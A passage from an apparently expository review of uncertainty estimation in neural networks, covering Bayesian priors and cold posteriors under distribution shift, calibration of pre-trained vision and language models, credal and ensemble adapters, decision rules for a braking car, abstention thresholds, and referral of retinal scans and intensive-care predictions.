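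The argument about dead pixels also applies to any combination of inputs that stays constant in training. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are equally bright in every training image, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every small patch of an image, so the combination must be constant across patches for the argument to hold.

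This explains which distortions do the most damage. Random noise breaks almost every such regularity, and it was among the worst distortions for the Bayesian networks. Moving a digit sideways leaves its small patches unchanged, and the convolutional network handled this well. Izmailov and colleagues also tested noise added only in the 50 directions in which the training digits vary least. The Bayesian average lost much of its accuracy, while the single network was barely affected.

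A Bayesian might answer that the posterior is right, because a network can't learn what a bright corner means from training images that never had one, and the disagreement among the sampled networks reflects that ignorance. Izmailov and colleagues reply that the digits are still easy to recognize, and that a good model should still classify them correctly despite a little noise. Both are partly right. The posterior follows correctly from the prior, but hardly anyone believes this prior's implication that a speck in the corner is as likely to matter as a stroke in the middle. The extra disagreement also didn't produce better probabilities than an ensemble's, since the Bayesian network had much worse log loss and ECE on strongly distorted CIFAR-10 images.

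Deep ensembles avoid the problem because every member comes from standard training. Dropout and SWAG also stay close to the solution that standard training finds. Variational inference with independent weights avoids most of the problem because it approximates the exact posterior poorly, leaving out the dependence between weights. On noisy digits, a single fully connected network was 70.6% accurate, variational inference 62.5% and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 43.2%, although all three were about 98% accurate on clean digits.

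Ensembles are therefore robust partly because of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Without it, gradient training leaves the untested weights at their random starting values, which is also why ensemble disagreement in Young's linear model depended on the scale of the starting values.

Scarce data cause a similar problem, because a small sample leaves more combinations constant by chance. With 50 training digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 53.4% accurate on ordinary test digits, while a single network was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000 digits, both had the same accuracy, about 90%. Bayesian methods need a prior that contains real knowledge to help on small data sets, where they are supposed to help most.

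### Priors made for particular shifts

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose, called EmpCov, changes the prior for the first layer. They compute Σ, the covariance matrix of the training inputs, and give the weights a Gaussian prior with covariance

αΣ + εI,

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the training inputs vary a lot, the prior is wide. In a direction where they never vary, its variance is only ε. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 dead pixels in the example would add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

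This prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy on digits with Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. With impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 96.5%. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network with this prior was the only version that consistently matched the ensemble's log loss and ECE.

This prior gave no significant improvement on brightened or foggy digits. These distortions raise the average brightness, and adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights. Izmailov and colleagues designed another prior that keeps this sum close to zero. It greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits but did not help with Gaussian noise.

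A prior that helps under one shift can do harm under another. In one experiment, ten pixels in each training image revealed the digit's class, and the test images lacked this clue. A fully connected network was 90.8% accurate with the ordinary Gaussian prior and 87.0% accurate with EmpCov. The ten pixels accounted for much of the variation in the training inputs, so EmpCov encouraged large weights on them. EmpCov in effect treats whatever never varied in training as irrelevant and whatever varied a lot as useful, which is appropriate for noise in the corners but not for a misleading clue.

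These experiments used small networks and small images because the sampling takes so much computation. The proof doesn't depend on size, but the damage could be larger or smaller in a large network.

### Cold posteriors

A separate dispute concerns ordinary test data. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that Bayesian networks predicted better when they replaced the posterior with a sharper version,

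p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) · p(w))^(1/T),

with a temperature T well below 1. This T applies to the distribution over weights, unlike the temperature that divides a network's scores. In the earlier example with three possible networks, the posterior probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 they become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at T = 0.1 the first network has 99% of the weight. Lowering T to 0.1 has the same effect on the likelihood as including every training example ten times.

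Such a "cold posterior" understates uncertainty by design, so it shouldn't help if the model is right. Wenzel and colleagues found that the posterior at T = 1, the proper Bayesian setting, gave worse predictions than a single ordinary network. They asked why anyone should want to approximate the true posterior more accurately if it predicts poorly.

Data augmentation is one explanation for why cooling helps. Engineers often train on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each image, which carry extra information that the usual likelihood doesn't count properly. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code on CIFAR-10, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without augmentation. On film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

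Laurence Aitchison suggested in 2020 that the way people select training images also plays a part. Suppose a labeller would call a blurred animal a dog with probability 0.8 and a wolf with probability 0.2, and a data set keeps only images on which three labellers agree. All three say "dog" with probability 0.512 and "wolf" with probability 0.008, so 98% of such images it keeps are labelled "dog". The labels are then much less noisy than the likelihood assumes, and a sharper posterior partly corrects for this.

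Wenzel and colleagues themselves suspected that the Gaussian prior was the cause. *Priors Matter* (2025) explores this explanation in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and starts with very little data. It also cites a proof that temperature does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample. That can't hold for every shifted input, because cooling narrows the posterior for a dead pixel's weight, which no amount of data can do.

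Researchers still disagree about how settled the question is. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and they consider the idea of a flawed posterior one of the field's outdated misconceptions. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats the question as more open. It cites work in which augmentation did not account for the effect in every architecture, and other work that attributes it to a misspecified model, which underfits the data or overestimates the label noise. The CIFAR-10 experiment shows that augmentation can produce the effect, but not that it is the only cause.

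None of these explanations accounts for the exact posterior's failure under shift, because the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs used no augmentation and still failed on distorted images. Cooling helps there instead because it multiplies the prior variance by T for any weight the training data don't constrain. At T = 0.01, the standard deviation in the dead-pixel example falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Cooling therefore helped mainly against noise. It lowered accuracy on digits under some other distortions, and clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

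### Stating beliefs about functions

Function-space methods place the prior on the network's predictions, because people rarely have beliefs about individual weights. The prior can express, for example, the belief that predictions change smoothly with the input and become uncertain far from the data. In 2020, Ba-Hien Tran and colleagues proposed a prior of this kind modelled on Gaussian processes.

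Izmailov and colleagues doubt that ordinary Gaussian priors need replacing. On the film reviews, three priors of different shapes gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%, and they conclude that a network's architecture shapes its functions more than the prior on its weights does. That conclusion is reasonable for data like the training data, but under noise, changing the first layer's prior changed accuracy by 26 percentage points. Priors that perform equally well on ordinary test data can perform very differently after a shift. Lawal and colleagues found the same for Gaussian process kernels.

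A function-space prior doesn't avoid this choice. A prior that makes predictions uncertain away from the data works for a bird shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, but not for a noisy photograph of a cat, which the network should still label "cat". To treat the two differently, the prior has to encode which changes leave the right answer unchanged. Exact inference can't add that information, because it only computes what follows from the prior and the data.

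Supporters of Bayesian methods can fairly say that the distorted images exposed a bad prior rather than a fault in Bayes' rule. But better samplers won't necessarily make networks reliable under shift, because even a perfect sampler would reproduce the prior in every direction that the data leave open. Ensembles withstand noise better, partly because weight decay builds in the assumption that inputs which never varied in training should be ignored. If a pixel that was dead in training starts to carry real information after a shift, every member of the ensemble will ignore it, and their agreement will give no warning.

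## Do large pre-trained models change the picture?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single task from a single data set. Engineers now often start with a model that someone else has pre-trained on a very large collection of images or text, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. Broad pre-training might reduce overconfidence under shift because fewer inputs are new to the model. But the members of an ensemble may all make the same mistakes if they start from the same pre-trained model.

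### Vision models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches, were accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration worsened relatively slowly under distortion. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated under shift. More pre-training data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration, which seemed to depend more on architecture. One network, for example, had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

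In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six architectures on ImageNet and found that the three newest were underconfident rather than overconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy. As distortion got stronger, ECE fell for the newer models and rose for the older ones.

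Part of this improvement comes from being underconfident before the shift, as it did for SWAG. Suppose a model is 86% accurate with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points and its confidence by 15. The gap shrinks from nine points to four, even though confidence fell less than accuracy. If temperature scaling had first raised the average confidence to 86%, the same shift would leave the model overconfident by five points.

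Hekler and colleagues observed this effect. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 on ordinary photographs, but under the strongest distortion it raised the ECE of EVA, another new model, by 0.034. Confidence also tracked accuracy more closely in the new models than in the old ones, so initial underconfidence is only part of the explanation.

Results on satellite images are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features, by training only a small classifier on top of each. Eight encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on general photographs, and one was a random baseline. On clear images, the satellite and general encoders had almost the same ECE (0.034 and 0.038). Synthetic cloud at the third of five strengths reduced average accuracy across all the encoders from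 84% to 34% and raised the ECE to 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the general ones.

Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left these values at 0.403 and 0.251. Ensembles of five classifiers on the same encoder helped somewhat, but not reliably. For one encoder, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third strength of cloud and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The encoders' ranking by calibration on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud, so an engineer couldn't have chosen the right one in advance.

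Lehmann and colleagues suggest that pre-training on satellite images makes the features too stable. Under distortion, the satellite encoders' features changed less than the general encoders' did but lost just as much useful information, which may explain why the classifier's confidence stayed too high. This remains a hypothesis, because one satellite encoder had stable features and was still the least overconfident of all, and the two groups also differ in architecture and training methods. The encoders were kept frozen, so fine-tuning them might give different results.

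The pattern seen on web photographs also does not hold for medical images. On four medical data sets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were old or new. Good calibration on web photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated in a specialized field.

### Tokens and claims

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This is classification with tens of thousands of classes, so the usual calibration measures apply. But a user wants to know whether a claim is true, and token probabilities can be much lower or higher than the probability that the claim is true.

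A model asked for the capital of Australia might divide its probability between starting with "Canberra", "The" and "It", even though all three lead to the same answer. In a wrong answer, once the model has written "Syd", it may give the token "ney" a probability near 1. Multiplying the token probabilities along a sentence isn't a much better way to measure confidence in the claim. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.36, but much of the remaining probability may belong to other wordings of the same claim.

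Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to handle answers that differ only in wording. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose 12 of 16 answers mean Canberra, in three equally common wordings, and the other four all say Sydney in one wording. The entropy is 1.39 nats over the wordings and 0.56 nats over the meanings.

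A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, so the method can detect only errors that vary between samples. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compared semantic entropy with simpler scores on Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion weights. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, semantic entropy detected the model's own errors with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the entropy of the first answer token. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy was better at detecting when the researchers had replaced the supporting passage with a wrong one (0.68 against 0.57).

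Semantic entropy was also zero for most questions, so no threshold could separate those cases. These tests used short answers, where wording varies little and grouping by meaning helps least. The researchers were also promoting a rival method. Semantic entropy may do better on longer text.

### Calibration after fine-tuning

Pre-training minimizes log loss on the next token, which is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards probabilities that match how often each token follows. Preference training instead rewards whole answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Suppose that on a group of questions the model can't tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

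0.7q + 0.3(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this may only limit the effect. If the original probability of A was 0.7 and the penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best value of q is 0.99.

A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence, such as "80%". The model generates that figure as text, and it may not match the token probabilities, but anyone can check it against outcomes as they would a weather forecast. Manchingal and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which preference-trained models' stated confidence was often a better signal than their token probabilities. This fits the calculation above, but those models are now old, and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

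Their own measurements show how safety training affects confidence. They fine-tuned five versions of each of three language models and counted how often all five versions clearly favoured the same first token. For Gemma this happened on 38% of harmless requests and 97% of harmful ones, because every version began its response to the harmful requests with a refusal. High confidence on a harmful request means the model will almost certainly refuse. It doesn't measure whether any factual claim is true.

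Ordinary fine-tuning on single correct answers can also damage calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked Llama3-8B while it learned to answer school science questions. Its ECE was lowest early in fine-tuning, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. Two image classifiers showed the same pattern, much like the networks Guo and colleagues tested in 2017. Xie and colleagues propose saving the early model and penalizing later predictions for moving too far from its probabilities.

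### Bayesian and credal adapters

Computing a posterior over billions of weights is impractical, so researchers usually apply Bayesian methods to adapters. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes the model and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of its weight matrices. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as the matrix itself. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around the trained adapter weights, and BLoB learns a Gaussian over the adapter weights by variational inference. A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters separately and averages their predictions.

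Manchingal and colleagues keep the adapters' predictions as a credal set. Their rule gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability under any adapter is higher than every other answer's highest. If five adapters give Paris between 0.6 and 0.9 and Lyon at most 0.3, the answer is Paris. If a sixth gives Paris 0.4 and Lyon 0.5, the rule returns both. For longer answers, the method groups wordings by meaning and raises each group's upper bound by the total probability of the answers it did not generate.

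The table gives results for Gemma. ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions, and the adapters used for it were trained on a different set. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting a replaced passage.

| Method | ECE, CoQA | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Replaced passage, CoQA | Replaced passage, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first-token entropy | 0.156 | 0.095 | 0.739 | 0.568 |
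| Semantic entropy | 0.129 | 0.130 | 0.698 | 0.675 |
| Laplace-LoRA (diagonal) | 0.281 | 0.043 | 0.828 | 0.688 |
| LoRA ensemble, mutual information | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| Credal set from the same ensemble | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.873 | 0.882 |

Laplace-LoRA was the best calibrated on the new task, but its ECE was 0.281 on CoQA and 0.470 on TriviaQA with passages. At least 72% of its answers on TriviaQA were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.28 of the ECE there, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

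The credal set did better than averaging the same adapters in every column. But on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average's mutual information detected replaced passages better than the credal set did. Across three models, the credal rule gave a single answer to 31–48% of questions with the original CoQA passage, and to 4–8% when the passage was replaced. These results are promising, but they come from one group and from models with seven to nine billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

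### Random-set and Dirichlet language models

In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) applied the random-set method to tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has far too many subsets to use, so they grouped tokens with similar learned representations into 8,000 clusters and trained the model to output a belief for each token and each cluster. On a multiple-choice science test, this raised the accuracy of Llama2-7B from 83.2% to 89.6% and of Mistral-7B from 91.6% to 93.0%.

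The evidence for better uncertainty estimates is weaker. The simulated shift replaced the questions in CoQA and the answer options in the science test. On CoQA, the average credal width rose from 0.13 to 0.28, while the entropy of the standard Llama2 model rose from 0.39 to 0.90. These increases are about equal relative to how much each score varies between questions, at 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations. On the science test, the width rose only from 0.00 to 0.02, a smaller increase in standard deviations than that of the standard model's entropy.

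Mubashar and colleagues report no calibration error and don't compare their model with other uncertainty methods. Their loss has the same form as the loss for random-set image classifiers, so a perfect fit would again put no mass on groups. The clusters contain similar tokens rather than competing claims, so mass on a cluster may reflect only a choice between words.

Researchers have also applied evidential deep learning to language models. IB-EDL, from 2025, gives a fine-tuned model a Dirichlet output. To suppress excessive evidence, it adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much detail from the input can affect the prediction. Xie and colleagues compared their own method with IB-EDL and others on multiple-choice questions, and report that theirs was better calibrated. Suppressing evidence can reduce overconfidence, but the outputs are still not counts of what the model has learned.

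### Disagreement under a shared base

Adapters that share a base can't show uncertainty about the base. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) describes this loss with the chain rule of mutual information. If θ stands for the shared weights and φ for the small part that varies between members, then

I(y; θ, φ) = I(y; θ) + I(y; φ | θ).

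An ensemble on one base leaves out the first term and estimates the second for a single value of θ.

Suppose two adapters on one base model give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while two on another base model give 0.2 and 0.1. The mutual information across all four adapters is 0.280 nats. An engineer who has only the first base model would measure 0.010 nats.

Experiments with language models partly support this concern. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that fine-tuning one model from several random seeds barely changes its weights and that averaging gives only a marginal gain. This agrees with what Seligmann and colleagues found for text classifiers in 2023. But the five adapters in the credal study, which had different ranks, learning rates and samples of the training data, did disagree when the researchers replaced a passage, so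 deliberate variety can restore some disagreement. Manchingal and colleagues still warn that errors in the shared base model can survive even when every adapter agrees.

Training ensemble members separately from scratch doesn't always prevent the problem. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks for data arranged as linked points. The members started from different random weights but learned nearly the same function. When the inputs shifted and errors grew, averaging the members' predictions improved the log loss by less than 3%.

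Larger models may also disagree less with each other. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) argues that a large model may already act as an average of many smaller predictors. If one predictor varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 100 independent ones varies by only 0.02, so two such averages will nearly agree. In the paper's demonstration, disagreement between random forests fell as each forest got more trees. Part of this fall is justified, because averaging removes random variation. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake shared by all the predictors, and disagreement within the ensemble won't reveal it.

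Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that only ensembles of fully separate networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates. For the largest models, this would require repeating the pre-training several times, which few organizations could afford. Combining models from different developers would take less computation, but models trained on much of the same web text may share mistakes.

### Out of distribution relative to what?

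A bird is clearly out of distribution for a classifier trained on cats and dogs. But when a model is pre-trained on web text and the developer has not published that text, users often can't tell whether a question is new, similar to thousands of training examples or an exact copy of one.

Distribution shift can be judged against the adapters' training data or the base model's. ARC-Challenge was new to the adapters in the credal study, but the base model may have seen similar questions or even the test itself. Without any adapter, Gemma was already right on 94% of ARC-Challenge questions once the fifth with the highest first-token entropy were set aside. The low calibration errors on ARC-Challenge are therefore weak evidence about calibration on questions new to both the adapters and the base model.

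Researchers replace passages or distort images partly to control what changes. But supplying a wrong passage tests whether the model can detect that evidence is missing, not how it handles a subject its training didn't cover. Methods that measure distance from the training data face a related difficulty, because an engineer without the pre-training data can measure distance only from the fine-tuning examples.

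A user can instead define shift relative to a labelled sample from the intended use, as conformal prediction does. The user can then test calibration without access to the pre-training data, provided the sample was not in that data. The user can also detect when later inputs differ from the sample, but can't tell from this whether the base model has learned enough to handle the new inputs.

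## Using uncertainty estimates in safety-relevant decisions

An uncertainty estimate makes a system safer only if it changes what the system or its user does. This requires a rule that turns the estimate into an action, and two reasonable rules can give opposite actions for the same estimate.

### Whether to brake

Suppose a car's network assigns a mass of 0.90 to "clear", 0.01 to "blocked" and 0.09 to {clear, blocked}. Braking has a loss of 1 whether the road is clear or blocked. Driving on has a loss of 0 if the road is clear and 15 if it is blocked, so it has the lower expected loss when the probability of a blocked road is below 1/15, or about 0.067.

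The masses allow any probability of a blocked road between 0.01 and 0.10. The pignistic probability is 0.055, because it splits the uncommitted mass of 0.09 equally between "blocked" and "clear". At that probability, driving on has an expected loss of 0.825, which is lower than the loss from braking, so the car does not brake. At the worst-case probability of 0.10, the expected loss of driving on is 1.5, which is higher than the loss from braking, so the car brakes.

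*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) reviews the main rules. Most give each set of possible outcomes a single value, then average these values using the sets' masses as weights. The table shows the rules' results for the car. Braking has a loss of 1 under every rule except minimax regret.

| Rule | Value given to a set of outcomes | Cost of driving on | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
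| Pessimistic | Its worst outcome | 1.50 | Brake |
| Optimistic | Its best outcome | 0.15 | Drive on |
| Hurwicz, with index 0.5 | A weighted average of worst and best | 0.825 | Drive on |
| Pignistic | The plain average of all its outcomes | 0.825 | Drive on |
| Minimax regret | The largest regret | 1.40, against 0.99 for braking | Brake |

Regret is the loss from an action minus the loss from the best action for the true state of the road. Driving into a blocked road has a regret of 15 − 1 = 14, and braking on a clear road has a regret of 1.

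Every rule has a drawback. The pessimistic rule makes the car brake whenever the mass on the pair exceeds 0.067, even if nothing suggests an obstacle, so in fog the car might never move. The optimistic rule makes the car drive on even when it has no evidence either way. The Hurwicz rule needs a pessimism index, the weight given to the worst outcome, and the car brakes if the index is above 0.63. If the index is interpreted as the decision-maker's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly, choosing it requires the kind of single probability that belief functions are supposed to avoid.

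As described earlier, the pignistic rule depends on how the designer lists the outcomes, and this can change the car's action even when the evidence stays the same. If the list is "clear", "blocked by a vehicle" and "blocked by a person", the rule splits the uncommitted 0.09 equally among the three, so two thirds of it goes to a blocked road. The probability of a blocked road rises to 0.07, the expected loss from driving on rises to 1.05, and the car brakes.

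Minimax regret has a different weakness, which Denœux illustrates with a choice among four investments under complete ignorance. Adding a fifth investment makes the rule switch from one of the original four to another, even though it does not select the fifth.

Other rules can leave the choice undecided. Under the maximality rule, one action is better than another only if it has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the credal set. Driving on has a lower expected loss than braking if the probability of a blocked road is 0.01 and a higher one if it is 0.10, so the rule ranks neither action above the other. This accurately reflects the evidence, but the car still has to act. If its designer makes braking the default, the car brakes in this case, as it would under the pessimistic rule.

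Denœux also compares the arguments for the rules. Jean-Yves Jaffray extended the standard axioms of expected utility to belief functions and added a dominance axiom, which states that one set of outcomes is at least as desirable as another if its worst and best outcomes are each at least as good. His axioms imply that only the worst and best outcomes in a set matter, which excludes the pignistic rule. Smets defended the pignistic rule because people who are forced to bet can use it to avoid a guaranteed loss. The car example gives no reason to prefer either argument, because the pignistic rule agrees with the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5 when there are only two outcomes.

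Shafer replaces losses with weighted goals. For each goal, the belief and the plausibility that an action achieves it are added together and multiplied by the goal's weight. The action's score is the sum of these products. Denœux applies this to classifiers that may return several classes. In the earlier photograph example, suppose the goals are a correct answer with one class, with at most two and with at most three, weighted 1, 1 and 2. "Dog" can meet all three goals, so it scores (0.5 + 0.9) × 4 = 5.6. "Dog or wolf" can meet only the last two, so it scores (0.9 + 0.9) × 3 = 5.4. Raising the last weight to 3 changes the scores to 7.0 and 7.2, so the classifier returns the more cautious "dog or wolf". The weights control how cautious the classifier is, as the pessimism index does under the Hurwicz rule.

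### Putting the caution into the costs

A Bayesian can make the car brake without belief functions by assigning a larger loss to collisions. At a probability of 0.055, any collision loss above 18.2 is enough. But this also makes the car more cautious about well-understood risks. Suppose long experience shows that exactly 5.5% of such roads are blocked. There is then no ignorance for the pessimistic rule to penalize, so with a collision loss of 15 it lets the car drive on. The Bayesian rule with the larger loss still makes the car brake.

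Bayesians reply that, as with the two coins at the start, ignorance matters when the car can reduce it. Suppose the car can get a clear view by slowing slightly, which adds a loss of 0.2. It then brakes only if the road is blocked, so its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.255, much less than the 0.825 for driving on. If the risk is instead that a parked car will suddenly pull out, a second look reveals nothing and isn't worth the added loss.

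If the car can only brake or drive on, braking is the better choice only when the road is blocked in more than 63% of the cases where the evidence is uncommitted. If logs from past drives put this share at 10%, the overall probability of a blocked road is 0.019 and driving on has an expected loss of 0.285, so the pessimistic car's loss is more than three times as large as it needs to be. The Bayesian approach is better when such logs exist and still apply. After a shift they may not apply, which strengthens the case for the worst-case rule.

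That case also requires masses that measure a lack of evidence. In evidential deep learning with two classes, the result of Shen and colleagues gives a "don't know" mass of 2 / (2 + 1/λ) on every familiar input, where λ is a constant in the training loss. With λ = 0.05 this mass is 0.09, and if 1.1% of such roads are blocked, the network outputs the three masses in the example. The pessimistic car then brakes at a cost of 1, although the average cost of driving on is only 0.165. Changing λ to 0.01 lowers the "don't know" mass to 0.02 and the worst-case cost of driving on to 0.46, so the same car drives on.

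### Answering only when confident

Chow's rule is the best rule for selective prediction when the probabilities are right. It compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining. If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 10 and a referral to a doctor has a loss of 1, answering with confidence p has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), so the system should answer when its confidence is above 0.9.

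When nobody can state the losses, engineers plot the error rate (the risk) among answered cases against the share of cases answered. Researchers in this area call that share coverage, but it is unrelated to the coverage of a conformal prediction set, so "answer rate" is clearer here.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, stated its confidence with each answer, and answers below a confidence threshold were counted as abstentions. Without a threshold, it answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. With a threshold of 0.71, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% wrong. At 0.92, the error rate fell to 1.9%, but the model answered only 52 of the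 300 questions.

Ortiz then gave the model 6 frames from each video instead of up to 18. With the threshold still at 0.71, the answer rate fell to 53.7% and the error rate was 9.3%, almost the same as before. Ortiz considers this a failure because the model had lost two thirds of its evidence, yet its average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. But the error rate without a threshold had risen by only about four percentage points, so a two-thirds drop in confidence would not have been warranted. Abstention worked as intended at this threshold, although with fewer than 200 answers in each condition, the true error rates could differ by several points.

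Another of Ortiz's results supports the warning better. When the model used only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability it gave to its chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. This experiment used token probabilities and a different prompt, so a threshold on stated confidence might have behaved differently.

Nothing guarantees that a threshold will keep its error rate on new data. In the earlier label-shift example, a scan to which the model assigned a 0.9 probability of disease had an actual probability of only 0.5 in a clinic where the disease is rarer. A system that answers when the model's probability is above 0.85 would keep answering on such scans, and its error rate on them would rise from 10% to 50%. The clinic can observe the answer rate without labels, but it can measure the error rate only by finding out which diagnoses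 were right.

### Referring eye scans to doctors

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 35,126 retinal scans from the United States to detect cases serious enough for a specialist. They tested how accuracy changes when the scans with the highest uncertainty go to a doctor, using one test set from the United States and another of 2,929 scans from India, which had different patients, different cameras and noisier images.

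The table shows accuracy on the scans that remain after referral. Each ensemble had three members.

| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
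| Variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Ensemble of variational networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

On the US scans, referring half the cases to doctors raised the single network's accuracy on the rest by more than seven percentage points. On the Indian scans, the gain was 1.4 points, and it disappeared when 70% of cases were referred. The network was then 85.4% accurate on the scans it kept, which were those it was most certain about. The figures imply that it was about 86.5% accurate on the scans it referred, so referring scans at random would have worked as well.

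The ranking of methods also changed, so a hospital that chose a method using US data would probably have chosen the wrong one for India. Dropout was the best single-model method in the United States, but referral improved its results little on the Indian scans. Referral helped variational inference much more there, even though it was one of the least accurate methods on the US scans.

Band and colleagues emphasize a more dramatic result. When the models referred 70% of the Indian scans to doctors, the AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones on the rest fell from 0.92 to 0.55 for the single network and from 0.94 to 0.67 for the deep ensemble. This probably overstates the failure, because at high referral rates the models also refer cases they get right, which can lower the AUROC on the remaining scans. When half the Indian scans were referred, accuracy rose for all 12 methods, though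 only slightly for some.

The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. Without referral, the single network's AUROC was higher on the Indian scans (0.92) than on the US ones (0.87). The British National Health Service requires automated systems of this kind to detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout networks met this standard on the US scans, while essentially every method met it on the Indian scans. The standard covers diagnoses but not uncertainty estimates, so a system can meet it and still refer the wrong patients.

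In a second experiment, the networks learned from scans with at most moderate damage and were tested on 3,524 scans with severe damage. Accuracy rose steadily as more scans went to doctors, as intended. Dropout reached 100% accuracy at a referral rate of about 50%, nearly 20 percentage points lower than the single network needed. However, three methods, including the single network, gave low uncertainty to many severe cases they missed, so those scans would not have been referred to a doctor.

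These figures also leave out the doctor's own mistakes. Band and colleagues use total uncertainty, which includes noise, to choose which scans to refer, so some of the referred scans may be too blurred for the doctor to read as well.

### Unfamiliar patients and corrupted records

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether uncertainty estimates can warn intensive-care staff about patients unlike those in the training data. Their models used records from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict which patients would die in hospital. The records came from two US databases with about 21,000 and 38,000 stays. Most models predicted deaths about equally well, with an AUROC near 0.85.

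The researchers removed one group of patients at a time from the training data, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, then checked whether the models were more uncertain about that group. The models detected only newborns well. Detection of the other groups was unreliable and often close to chance.

Failing to flag an unfamiliar group of patients does no harm if the model still predicts well for them, and many of these patients had records similar to those of other patients. But for emergency admissions in one database, the AUROC for predicting death was only 0.71 to 0.74. A hospital using a model trained on other kinds of patients would have received worse predictions without warning, and might have noticed only after treating many patients.

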